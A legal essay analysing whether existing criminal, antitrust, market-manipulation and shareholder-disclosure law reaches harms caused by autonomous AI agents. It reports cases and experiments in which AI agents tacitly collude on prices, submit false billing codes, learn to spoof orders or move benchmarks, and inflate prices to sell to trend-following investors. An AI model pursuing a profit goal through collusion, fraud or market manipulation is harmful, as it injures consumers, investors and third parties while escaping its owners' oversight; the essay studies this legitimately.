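**Recklessness.** Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay think this is a promising way to deal with harmful AI agents because it concerns a decision a human actually made, which was to deploy the agent. They argue that deployers will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk as evidence accumulates about how persistently agents pursue their goals. For pricing, the experiments by Fish and colleagues are more direct evidence than Gervais and Nay's own tests, and an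 owner who had read them could hardly be surprised by a price of 20.

Prosecuting the owner for recklessness might work for crimes that require only recklessness. It doesn't work for criminal price fixing, because the Supreme Court held in Gypsum, a 1978 case about wallboard makers, that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in judging such business decisions. A person also can't recklessly conspire, since conspiracy requires intent. And if the agents only respond to each other's posted prices, the owner is disregarding a risk of lawful conduct.

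Under the doctrine of **wilful blindness**, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who turns off an agent's logs after an engineer warns that the agent might be emailing a competitor would probably meet this test.

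Gervais and Nay would go further: they say that failing to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may support an inference of awareness. That seems too much to infer from the failure alone. An owner who never thinks to run a test may be careless, but has not avoided confirming something they suspected. Still, Asil and Wollmann have a point that firms might choose to stay ignorant of how their software works.

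Under the doctrine of **innocent agency**, if a thief sends a small child into a shop to take something, the law treats the thief as the one who stole it. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes the English version, in which the planner is guilty as the principal because the person who does the act doesn't know the facts that make it criminal. A program is an even simpler case because it is a tool. An owner who orders an agent to email competitors and arrange a cartel can't blame the agent for sending the emails.

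But the doctrine needs a guilty planner. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines the opposite arrangement, in which an AI agent divides a crime into harmless-looking tasks and hires a different person for each. The workers know too little to be guilty, and nobody can prosecute the planner because it is a program. The two pricing agents leave a similar gap if neither owner knows what the agents are doing, but in their case the acts themselves are also legal.

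**Corporate liability.** A US company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees and agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In law, an "agent" is normally a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A firm can therefore be responsible for what its program does, but it doesn't automatically acquire a guilty mind from the program.

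Asil and Wollmann would let it acquire one. They rely partly on Hilton Hotels, a 1972 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a company's conviction under the Sherman Act and said that it didn't matter whether the evidence would have convicted an employee. This shows that a company can be guilty when no individual is, but a person had still done the act. Hilton's purchasing agent admitted threatening a supplier, against the company's instructions. The ruling is better authority for the view that telling an agent to obey the law may not protect the company if the agent breaks it.

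Some courts have also combined what different employees know. In a 1987 case, the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, although the knowledge needed to recognise the violation may have been spread among several employees. Other courts have resisted combining knowledge in this way. In the two-firm example, one employee might know that the agent follows the rival's price, and another that the rival uses an agent too. Together, they would give the firm the same knowledge as an owner who has worked out what is happening, and that owner hasn't committed a crime. Asil and Wollmann acknowledge that purposes are harder to combine than facts.

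Asil and Wollmann's boldest suggestion is that courts could find criminal intent in the program itself. When asked to choose one profit-maximising strategy for a market with two sellers, ChatGPT chose collusion. In answer to other questions, it described collusion as illegal and harmful to consumers. They compare ChatGPT to a psychopath, who knows that an act is wrong but does not care, and is still legally responsible for it.

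The evidence is thin. When researchers posed as a rival and proposed a joint 20% increase, the model accepted in one session and replied in another that it had no authority to accept. The comparison also ignores the purpose of punishment. Gervais and Nay reject machine guilt because no one can meaningfully blame or punish an AI system. Asil and Wollmann would punish the company instead, which makes more sense, but they limit their theory to overt communication, so it would not cover the two-firm example either.

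### The Justice Department's position

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said in a San Francisco speech on 14 May 2026 (*Old Crime, New Code*) that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it. It matters what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, but not who wrote the code. Good legal advice beforehand is no defence, because the government doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was a crime.

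Glad's main example is two competitors that feed non-public data about prices or capacity into the same model and follow its recommendations. Glad thinks there may be a criminal agreement if each understood that its data would shape the recommendations the other received. The speech also covers people who conspire first and then use AI agents to coordinate for them, which is a modern form of the Messenger scenario.

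Glad suggested that a general-purpose language model could become the hub of a cartel, because most AI providers train on user inputs by default. This is less likely than it sounds, because business contracts often exclude such training, and a model that learned a firm's prices months ago would be a poor guide to what that firm will charge tomorrow.

Glad did not discuss competitors that share no data, as in the two-firm example, where each owner relies on a system but contributes nothing to one that the other firm uses. Glad also said that the test of a business leader's intent is whether they knowingly relied on a system for something that would have been illegal if they had done it themselves. The owners could lawfully watch each other's prices and match them by hand, so they seem to lack that intent. Glad said that the speech was not a preview of a charging theory.

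Prosecutors have little experience with criminal cases over pricing algorithms. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* states that the Antitrust Division has yet to bring a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. That is true of recent shared pricing software, but A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* cites David Topkins' 2015 plea agreement. Topkins and other online poster sellers had agreed on prices themselves and used algorithms to carry out the agreement, so the case did not raise the question of whether software could form one. The Justice Department also considered criminal charges over RealPage's rent-setting software but chose a civil case. Under the settlement, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old.

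In the speech, Glad cited the dismissal of the Atlantic City hotel case as an example of a court finding no agreement among competitors, but the Third Circuit reversed that dismissal about eleven weeks later. The reversal helps Glad's argument about shared data but doesn't extend it to firms that share nothing. A criminal jury would also need much stronger evidence than a civil complaint does.

### The argument that AI agents defeat criminal intent

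Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, doubt that existing criminal law is adequate. They imagine a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent starts using false billing codes that bring in more money. Billing this way is health care fraud if done "knowingly and willfully", but no human at the hospital acted with that intent. The managers may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for the offence.

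Peterson and Nolette see the same difficulty in prosecuting the hospital itself, because a company's guilt normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Treating the agent as an employee might not help, since its reasoning may be too opaque for a court to tell what it intended. They expect prosecutors to turn to civil law in the meantime, and suggest that legislatures might require a less culpable mental state for some crimes.

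This argument is convincing for an owner who never knew, but less so once the money starts to arrive. A hospital whose receipts rise without a change in its patients has a reason to look at the bills, and managers who find false codes and keep submitting them are knowingly committing fraud. Glad is probably right that software leaves more records than a traditional cartel, and that engineers, product managers and others can testify about what the company knew. An opaque model is only a limited obstacle, because the prosecutor is trying to prove what the managers knew, and their messages and dashboards may show that.

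Glad disagrees with Peterson and Nolette less than it appears, because Glad describes people who know they are sharing data with competitors, while Peterson and Nolette describe people who don't know what their software is doing.

The two firms would be harder to prosecute than the hospital. One hospital can commit fraud by itself, so the only thing missing is a human who knew. A legislature could fill that gap by criminalizing negligent supervision of a billing agent. The same change to price-fixing law would not make the two firms guilty, however careless their owners had been, because the firms would still not have agreed on a price.

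## Market manipulation by trading agents that never communicate

Market manipulation means giving other traders a false picture of supply or demand, or pushing a price to a level that ordinary buying and selling would not produce. People can do this with words, such as a false rumour about a company, or by trading. In a wash sale, for example, someone sells shares to an account they secretly control, so other traders see activity even though the owner has not changed. In a corner, a trader buys up most of the supply of a commodity and then charges an extreme price to people who have promised to deliver it.

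A person can manipulate a market alone, so manipulation laws generally don't require an agreement. This removes the main obstacle to a case against the two pricing agents. A regulator must instead prove that someone had a particular state of mind, that the trading misled others or distorted the price, or both.

### What each rule requires

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

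| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that creates active trading or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | A manipulative or deceptive device | Scienter |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause one |
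| CFTC Rule 180.1 | A manipulative or deceptive device | Intent or recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Placing a bid or offer | Intent to cancel it before execution |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | Trades or orders that are likely to give a misleading signal or secure an abnormal or artificial price | None |
| EU criminal directive | Trades or orders that actually do so, at least in serious cases | Intent |

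Any large purchase can raise a price, so under section 9(a)(2) the trader's purpose separates manipulation from ordinary buying. Section 10(b) is broader, but courts disagree about whether it covers real trades made in the open. Some courts accept that a real trade is manipulative if the trader made it only to move the price. In 2001 the Third Circuit required that the trader also do something else that puts false information into the market.

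To prove price manipulation in commodities, the CFTC must show that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused the artificial price, and that they specifically intended to cause it. A price is artificial if it does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. In 2018 a federal judge rejected the CFTC's case against DRW, a trading firm whose bids had moved the daily settlement price of a futures contract in its favour. DRW was willing to buy at the prices it bid and believed the contract was worth more, and the CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial.

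Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, lets the CFTC rely on recklessness but still requires some deception. The CFTC accused Kraft of buying $90 million of wheat futures without planning to use the wheat, so that sellers of physical wheat would think it had another source and cut their prices. In 2015 a judge held that the rule covers only fraudulent conduct and let the case proceed. Kraft's purchases were real, but they allegedly sent a false signal about what it would do with the futures.

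Article 12 of the EU regulation is the easiest of these rules to breach, because it depends on the effect of the trading. If a regulator shows that the trading gave a misleading signal or produced an artificial price, the firm can defend itself by proving that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator formally accepts. National law must set the maximum fine for companies at 15% of annual turnover or more. A separate directive requires member states to make intentional manipulation a crime, with a maximum prison term of at least four years.

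### Proving intent from a program's design

Michael Coscia was the first trader US federal prosecutors charged with spoofing. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the Seventh Circuit opinion upholding his conviction, describes one of his trades in copper futures. His program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so that demand seemed to be rising, and someone bought the five contracts. Next, the program did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, until someone sold it five. It then cancelled the large orders.

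The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second and, at the standard size of a copper contract, would have earned about $62.50. The program repeated such trades tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

The parties disputed whether Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders, so cancelling is weak evidence by itself. The program's design was much better evidence. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once someone had filled part of a large order or all of the small one. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the program, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.

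The trading records fitted this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders. Ripple distinguished Coscia's large orders from lawful conditional ones, such as an order to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Someone who places a conditional order wants it to execute if the condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to execute.

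If Coscia had instead told a learning agent to maximise profit, and it had found the same pattern by trial and error, nobody would have asked for a decoy and the code would contain no cancellation rule for a jury to read. Starkweather and Nelken (2019) make a similar point in *Artificial Intent* about neural networks, whose designers may be unable to explain why they produce a particular output. The fill rates, which supported an inference about what Coscia wanted at his trial, would be just as lopsided, but they would show only what the agent does.

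Engineers could still produce some evidence by running the agent in a simulated market to see whether it cancels its large orders whenever a small one fills. If the firm ran this test before using the agent, the results would help show what its managers knew. As with pricing agents, a firm that never ran the test would leave less evidence.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing as a strategy for a learning trader. Later experiments let programs discover manipulation for themselves.

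### A program that learned to move a benchmark

*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments that Rauterberg ran with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They simulated a stock market with a trading program whose only goal was profit. The program also held a contract whose value depended on the average price of the day's trades, weighted by volume. Many real contracts use such benchmarks.

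The program learned to trade heavily and at a loss, because the trades moved the benchmark and the contract gained more than the trades cost. Suppose a firm has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average price. If its program can raise that average by 10 cents, the firm receives an extra $100,000, so the strategy pays even if the program loses $40,000 on its trades. The researchers trained two programs separately, with different learning methods, and both found this kind of strategy.

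The traders who dealt with the program had little reason to complain, since part of what it lost trading went to them. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) reports that the losers included third parties with the opposite exposure to the benchmark. These people may not trade in the market at all, so they are poorly placed to notice the manipulation.

Rauterberg thinks a person who intentionally traded this way would plausibly have committed manipulation. The programs' designers had no such intention. Article 12 would cover the conduct anyway, because it includes behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. In US commodity markets, recklessness might be arguable if a firm gave one program both a benchmark contract and the freedom to trade in the market that sets the benchmark, because the incentive to manipulate is fairly obvious. The CFTC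 would still have to show deception.

That experiment had a single manipulator. Two trading agents can also coordinate with each other, and the result may look quite unlike manipulation.

### Two traders who hold back

Suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, and two AI agents each work out from lawful research that it is worth $112. They can buy before anyone else finds out, but buying raises the price. A market maker, a dealer that stands ready to trade with anyone, sees only the total of all orders, including those from noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. The market maker can't tell which orders come from informed traders, so it raises the price a little for each share that traders buy beyond the number they sell.

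Economists call this a Kyle market, after Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Let v be the gap between the true value and the expected one, here $12. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' orders in thousands of shares, and let λ be the price rise for each thousand shares. On average, the first agent's profit in thousands of dollars is

(v − λ(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁

Each agent buys v/(3λ) if it chooses its best response to the other, and v/(4λ) if the two choose their orders together to maximise their joint profit. In the standard version Tran and Yu use, λ is about 0.47, so competing agents buy 0.71 thousand shares for each dollar of the gap and cartel members buy 0.53 thousand. They call these numbers the traders' intensity.

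| | Shares each agent buys | Average price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 8,500 | $108.00 | $34,000 |
| Both hold back | 6,400 | $106.00 | $38,000 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 6,400 and 9,500 | $107.50 | $29,000 and $43,000 |

Each agent earns 9/8 of the competitive profit by holding back. An agent that stops holding back immediately gains about $5,000. If both agents then compete permanently, it loses about $4,000 in every later period with similar news. Under this punishment, holding back is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The two sellers in the pricing example need a similar discount factor, 0.50, when they can react the next day.

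But unlike the sellers, who could see each other's prices, the traders can't see each other's orders. When one agent cheats, the price rises by an extra $1.50. In the standard version, scaled to this example, noise traders alone typically move the price by $5 to $6. An agent would therefore find it very hard to tell from a single price whether its rival had cheated.

The market maker may also realise that the agents are holding back. It will then treat each extra share ordered as stronger evidence of good news and raise the price further. By the same equations, this cuts the agents' extra profit from 12.5% to about 6%, and noise traders then pay for that profit through worse prices.

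### Whether trading programs learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which Q-learning programs replaced the informed traders. The market also had noise traders, a market maker and long-term investors who ignored new information. The programs earned profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that this happened when noise was low or high, but not in between.

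The two cases have different causes. With little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which a price beyond some threshold sets off a period of aggressive trading. This makes deviating from the strategy unprofitable. With a lot of noise, the programs all made the same mistake. An aggressive order sometimes loses money by chance, and a program that records the loss may stop placing such orders, so it never gathers the data that would show they are profitable on average. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

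The second mechanism works without any response from the other trader. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading technology, warns more generally that learning agents may make the same errors if they are trained on similar data or run the same model. Markets can often absorb naive traders' mistakes because those mistakes partly cancel out, but shared mistakes don't.

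At the standard noise level, Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel behavior. Yet when one trader deviated from this pattern, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. A program that counted only current-period rewards, so that later punishment could not deter it, restrained its trading even more. The effect disappeared when the programs also learned from orders they had not placed. With much less noise, the rival did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. This only partly supports the idea that price triggers deter traders from deviating.

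Tran and Yu's language-model traders are another reason not to infer too much from high profits. One small model, trained by trading against copies of itself, learned to order exactly one unit for each unit of the value gap, an intensity of 1. In a market with twice the standard noise, the competitive intensity is 1.41 and the cartel's is 1.06, so the model seemed to be colluding and earned about as much as a cartel member would. But it traded the same way when it had no rival to collude with. GPT-5.5, set to reason before answering, traded almost exactly at the competitive level.

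Goldstein argues that such experiments are credible guides to real markets because AI agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That seems too optimistic, because a real market differs from a simulated one whether or not the agents know it. Goldstein also says that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. So there is decent evidence that simple learning programs can hold back in their trading, much weaker evidence that they do so by threatening each other, and no direct evidence of how common either is in real markets.

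Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That is true in the legal sense, but the conduct lowers other traders' profits and affects the price whatever it is called. The price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value when the agents compete, but only halfway when they hold back.

### Where the false signal is

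The spoofing rule doesn't apply because both agents place real orders and keep the shares they buy. Section 9(a)(2) doesn't apply either, because it requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. The agents' purchases raise the price from $100 to $106, but the agents profit more if nobody follows them, because other buyers would raise the price the agents pay.

Section 10(b) and Rule 180.1 would require deception, which is hard to find here. Traders may generally keep their own research secret, and they have no duty to buy more shares so that the price reflects what they know. Proving recklessness doesn't remove the need for deception, because the trader must have been reckless about misleading someone. If the agents used inside information, their trading could be illegal, but that would be true even if they competed with each other.

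If the agents are trading futures instead of shares, the ban on artificial commodity prices offers a better argument. Competition would have raised the price to $108, and a corner also distorts prices by keeping something off the market. But if only one trader had discovered the news, the average price would also have been $106, and few people would call that price artificial. The CFTC would also have to prove specific intent, which is missing if the owners asked the agents only for profit.

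An EU regulator would not have to prove intent, but I think it would probably still lose, even under the broadest of these rules. It could argue that $106 is a misleading signal or an abnormal price, since two informed traders would normally produce $108. But the price has moved in the right direction, and a single informed trader would produce the same price.

Traders can also hold back when they have no special information. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) considers two agents that each have to sell a large holding of the same asset. Each agent's sales lower the price for the other, so both might do better if they learned to sell at different times. A false signal is even harder to identify in that case, because a seller who waits reveals nothing about the asset's value.

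### Joint strategies that do mislead

In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji study programs that anticipate how current trades will change the market later. The simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs, who normally bet against mistaken prices but have limited means to do so.

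When the asset's value rose, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above the new value. The positive-feedback investors followed, and the programs then sold to them as the price fell. Goldstein reports that simpler Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not do this. Although the planning programs sent no messages, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the result as coordination to manipulate positive-feedback investors.

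These trades are as real as the ones in the earlier example, but they mislead people. An agent that believes a share is worth $112 and buys it for $106 is acting on that belief. If it pays $116 to open a position, the purchase usually makes sense only if it expects someone else to pay more. Other investors see strong demand and reasonably take it as a sign of value, even though the agents buying the share think it is overpriced.

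For human traders, this would be a good case under section 9(a)(2), because the strategy is profitable only if it induces others to buy. With learning agents, the SEC would have to find a person whose purpose was to induce others to buy. An owner who asked for profit and never looked at the strategy would not have had that purpose. Article 12 looks much easier to apply, since the agents' purchases give a misleading signal about demand whatever the owners intended. An EU criminal prosecutor would still face the same difficulty as the SEC.

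In US commodity markets, Rule 180.1 lies somewhere in between. If a firm saw its agent inflate prices in a simulation and used it anyway, the CFTC could plausibly argue that the firm was reckless about misleading others. Exchanges' own rules can also help. Starkweather and Nelken quote one that bans orders placed with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading, even if there is no fraud. An exchange can discipline members who break such a rule, but it can't imprison anyone.

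Starkweather and Nelken also consider two systems that learn to spoof together. One agent could place and cancel the large orders while the other placed the small orders and took the profit, and they could swap roles later. This would hide much of the evidence that exposed Coscia. An exchange official testified that it was unusual for one trader to cancel small and large orders at different rates. If two firms divided the orders, each might have only one typical order size and one cancellation rate at any time.

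Prosecutors would still have to prove under the US rule that someone intended the cancellations. A regulator applying Article 12 could treat the large orders as misleading without proving intent or an agreement between the firms, but it would first have to notice that the two sets of orders were connected.

### Why US antitrust law may not fill the gap

US manipulation law probably doesn't reach traders who merely hold back. Antitrust law is also hard to apply, even though the harm comes from reduced competition, because the Sherman Act requires an agreement. There is even less evidence of an agreement between the traders than between the two sellers, since the traders can't see each other's orders.

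For securities there is a second obstacle. In Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of agreeing on unlawful conditions for buyers of newly issued shares, such as promises to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims, even though the investors had alleged an agreement. It considered four things:

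- whether securities regulators had authority over the conduct
- whether they used that authority
- whether applying both bodies of law could lead to conflicting requirements
- whether the conduct was central to the markets that securities law regulates

The Court worried that juries in different cases would struggle to distinguish forbidden conduct from similar conduct that the SEC allows, and that banks would therefore avoid useful cooperation. The same concern applies to agents that trade shares. The SEC supervises trading and enforces the manipulation rules. An antitrust court would have to decide how many shares an independent trader should have bought, even though securities law lets the trader buy as few as it likes.

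*Billing* was about securities and does not block every antitrust case about finance. Its effect on futures is less clear. In 2015 several large banks pleaded guilty under the Sherman Act to conspiring to fix prices in the currency market. Their traders had coordinated in an online chat room, and agents that never communicate would leave no such record.

### Whether the EU rules are enough

Some lawyers think EU law is already adequate because Article 12 doesn't require intent or an agreement. Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial markets law at Bocconi University, told Butler for *Trading bots are evolving* that the current rules "shouldn't be revised". These include the EU's main directive on financial markets, which requires firms to test and monitor their trading algorithms. Annunziata would instead give supervisors better tools for detecting manipulation and have developers build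 in circuit breakers that stop an agent before it risks manipulating the market.

*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) finds significant gaps in the same framework. It argues that the definition of manipulation is unclear and should focus more directly on harm, and that liability and enforcement differ too much between member states. Supervisors also depend on trading venues for much of their information and lack effective surveillance across markets. This would make it harder to detect two agents that spoof together on different venues, because neither venue's data would show the whole pattern.

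Annunziata and Azzutti agree that supervisors need better technology. Annunziata seems right that the existing rules cover agents that inflate a price and sell to investors who follow it, since Article 12 already applies to misleading signals even when there is no intent to mislead. Azzutti's case for a clearer definition is stronger for agents that hold back, because a regulator could detect their conduct perfectly and still not know whether an unusually small price movement counts as an artificial price.

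The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told Butler that AI manipulation was "a realistic concern" but that it had no specific information or statistics showing that such manipulation was already happening. That is a reason to improve surveillance before rewriting the definition. But a circuit breaker stops an agent that moves the price too sharply, so it would do little about agents that profit by moving the price less than competitors would. Better surveillance would not do much about them either.

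## Shareholder groups, takeover rules and securities fraud

Some securities rules apply to investors who act together even if they never distort a price. Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares to disclose the stake. Without a rule about groups, ten allies could each buy 4.9% and together control nearly half the company without having to disclose their stakes. So when two or more investors act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares, the law treats them as one person and adds their stakes together.

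The statute doesn't mention an agreement, but the SEC's Rule 13d-5, which dates from the 1970s, applies when two or more persons "agree to act together". Most of the debate about groups has been over how much the word "agree" should matter.

### What courts accept as proof of a group

In 2006 two hedge funds, TCI and 3G, came to believe the railway company CSX would be worth more under different policies. By April 2007 they owned more than 5% of CSX's shares between them, but they did not disclose that they were a group until December. A trial judge found that they had formed the group by February 2007. The judge relied on their existing relationship, their exchanges of views about CSX, their parallel preparations for a fight over board seats, and 3G's pattern of buying shares right after meetings with TCI.

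In *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the Second Circuit sent the case back for more precise findings because the trial judge had found only that the funds' activities were "products of concerted action". A group requires a "formal or informal understanding" between its members about acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of shares. A court may infer that understanding from circumstantial evidence.

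In *CSX Decision Narrows Definition of Section 13(d) Groups*, the activist investor Phillip Goldstein (2011) welcomed the ruling because it meant that an allegation of concerted action was not enough. That is a fair reading, but the court's objection was mainly about the purpose of the funds' cooperation. If agents never communicate, it is doubtful that they cooperate at all in the legal sense.

The closest human precedent is the "wolf pack", in which several hedge funds buy into the same company at about the same time, usually around a lead activist, without an agreement. They don't need one because each has its own reason to buy. One study found that a company's shares rise by about 7% on average around the time an activist discloses its stake, so a fund that guesses an activist is buying can profit by buying before the disclosure. Each sympathetic shareholder also makes the activist's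 campaign more likely to succeed, which gives the next fund a reason to join.

In *Hallwood Realty Partners, L.P. v. Gotham Partners, L.P.* (Calabresi, 2002), the Second Circuit upheld a trial judge's finding that several investors in Hallwood, a property partnership, had not formed a group. The stakes that the three largest investors reported at various times add up to about 30%. The investors had met and discussed Hallwood over several years, and two of them had begun a burst of purchases in the same week. A private investigator, sent by Hallwood to pose as an investor, testified that one firm's representative had described a group planning a takeover. Such evidence can prove a group, but a judge has to decide whether it justifies an inference of collusion, not just check it against a list of factors.

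### The SEC's attempt to drop the word "agree"

In 2022 the SEC proposed removing the reference to an agreement from Rule 13d-5, so that "concerted actions" could be enough to form a shareholder group, depending on the facts. Supporters thought this would stop sophisticated investors from evading disclosure. Opponents said that it exceeded the SEC's authority and contradicted decades of court decisions, and that it would make shareholders afraid to talk to each other.

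The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) abandoned this change and offered guidance instead. The SEC said it had never meant to find a group without some evidence of an agreement, arrangement, understanding or concerted action. Under the guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement, but there must be signs of a common purpose, "such as an informal arrangement or coordination". Neither similar actions nor a conversation between shareholders is conclusive by itself. But an investor may form a group with others if it privately tells them that it is about to disclose a large stake, in order to get them to buy, and they buy as a direct result.

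The SEC's staff have since made smaller changes. Hogan Lovells' *SEC staff updates guidance on Section 13 beneficial ownership reporting rules* (2025) reports that in one example the staff replaced "agreed to act together" with "acted as a group". In January 2026 the staff accepted that a bank does not form a group with its clients just by selling them derivatives in the ordinary course of business, according to Mayer Brown's *No-Action Letter on "Group" Reporting*. In September 2026 the staff issued new answers on how far passive shareholders can engage with companies and each other. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* describes these answers as consistent with the 2023 guidance.

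Some investors want the SEC to go back to requiring an agreement. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining "Group" Status of Investors* (2026) gives the example of a mutual fund manager and an activist who discuss a company, separately decide that they like it, and both buy shares. The Committee worries that the SEC could treat the purchases as the extra evidence it needs to find that the two formed a group. This is a reasonable concern, but the Committee also wants "documented evidence of a meeting of the minds" before anyone infers an agreement from parallel trading. That would be stricter than the courts have been, and it would protect conspirators who wrote nothing down.

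### Three agents with 4% each

Suppose three funds each use an AI agent to buy shares in the same US company. The agents never communicate, but each reads the others' public trades and buys more when the others buy. Public trade reports don't name the buyer, so the agents have to recognise each other from trading patterns or from the holdings that large investment managers report up to 45 days after each quarter. Each agent buys 0.2% of the company every trading day and stops at 4%. After 20 trading days, the funds hold 12% between them.

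If the funds are not a group, section 13(d) requires no disclosure, because no fund has passed 5%. If they were a group from the start, their combined stake passed 5% on day 9, when each fund held only 1.8%. The filing they must then make depends on what kind of investors they are and what they want.

| Status of the three funds | What they file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Not a group | Nothing under section 13(d) | None |
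| Group that wants to influence control of the company | Schedule 13D: members, source of funds, plans and any arrangements about the shares | Day 14, five business days after passing 5% |
| Group of passive investors | Schedule 13G, a much shorter form | Day 14 |
| Group of passive institutions, such as registered investment advisers | Schedule 13G | Five business days after the end of the month in which they pass 10% |

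If the funds disclosed on day 14, they would still have 3.6% of the company left to buy. If the company is worth $1 billion, those shares would cost $36 million, and a 7% price rise would add about $2.5 million. The price rise would probably be smaller for a group with no plans to influence the company.

If the funds are a group, section 16 of the same statute also applies to them once they together pass 10%, on day 17. It lets a company recover the profit that a holder of more than 10% makes by buying and selling its shares within six months. The rule covers each member of a group and requires no proof of bad intent. Some passive institutions are exempt, but a fund without an exemption could owe a lot of money if its agent trades the shares every day.

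The SEC also doesn't have to prove scienter to show that a group failed to file on time, as a federal appeals court held in 1978. So the managers' ignorance of what their agents were doing would not excuse them. The SEC would still have to prove that there was a group, which is difficult.

A court would probably find no group, because the evidence is much weaker than in *Hallwood*, where the investors at least knew and talked to each other. The SEC's best argument would be that the agents coordinated their purchases, because each bought in response to the others. But traders often buy because others are buying, and this doesn't give them a common purpose. Even if every agent had calculated that sympathetic investors with a 12% stake would push the company to sell a division, the funds would share a goal without having an understanding about how to pursue it.

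Stopping at 4% wouldn't change this. Judge Winter, writing separately in the Second Circuit case, noted that an investor may buy 4.9% and stop there solely to avoid disclosure. The 2022 proposal would have given the SEC a better argument by removing the word "agree", but the SEC would still have had to show concerted action.

Even a successful case might achieve little. The court in *CSX* refused to stop the funds from voting their shares, because they had disclosed the group about six months before the shareholders' meeting. The court in *Hallwood* held that a company can't claim damages for a breach of section 13(d). In a later case, two investors accused of being a secret group attached the company's complaint to their own filings and denied the accusation. McDermott's *Schulte Roth & Zabel Secures Important Win for Activist Investors*, written by the winning side's lawyers, reports that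 the Second Circuit considered this enough to inform shareholders. The three funds could probably end a private lawsuit by filing late, though the SEC could still fine them.

### Takeover rules on acting in concert

European takeover rules also add together the stakes of investors who cooperate, but with much more serious consequences. Under the UK's Takeover Code, an investor whose purchases take its holding to 30% of a company's voting rights must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the investor paid in the previous 12 months. The Code counts the shares of anyone "acting in concert" with the investor, meaning people who have a formal or informal agreement or understanding and cooperate under it to obtain control.

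The EU's 2004 takeover directive has a similar definition, which requires an agreement, "either express or tacit, either oral or written". Each member state sets its own threshold for a compulsory offer. Germany's takeover law also covers investors who coordinate "in another manner", but they must still reach an understanding about voting or otherwise work together to change the company's strategy.

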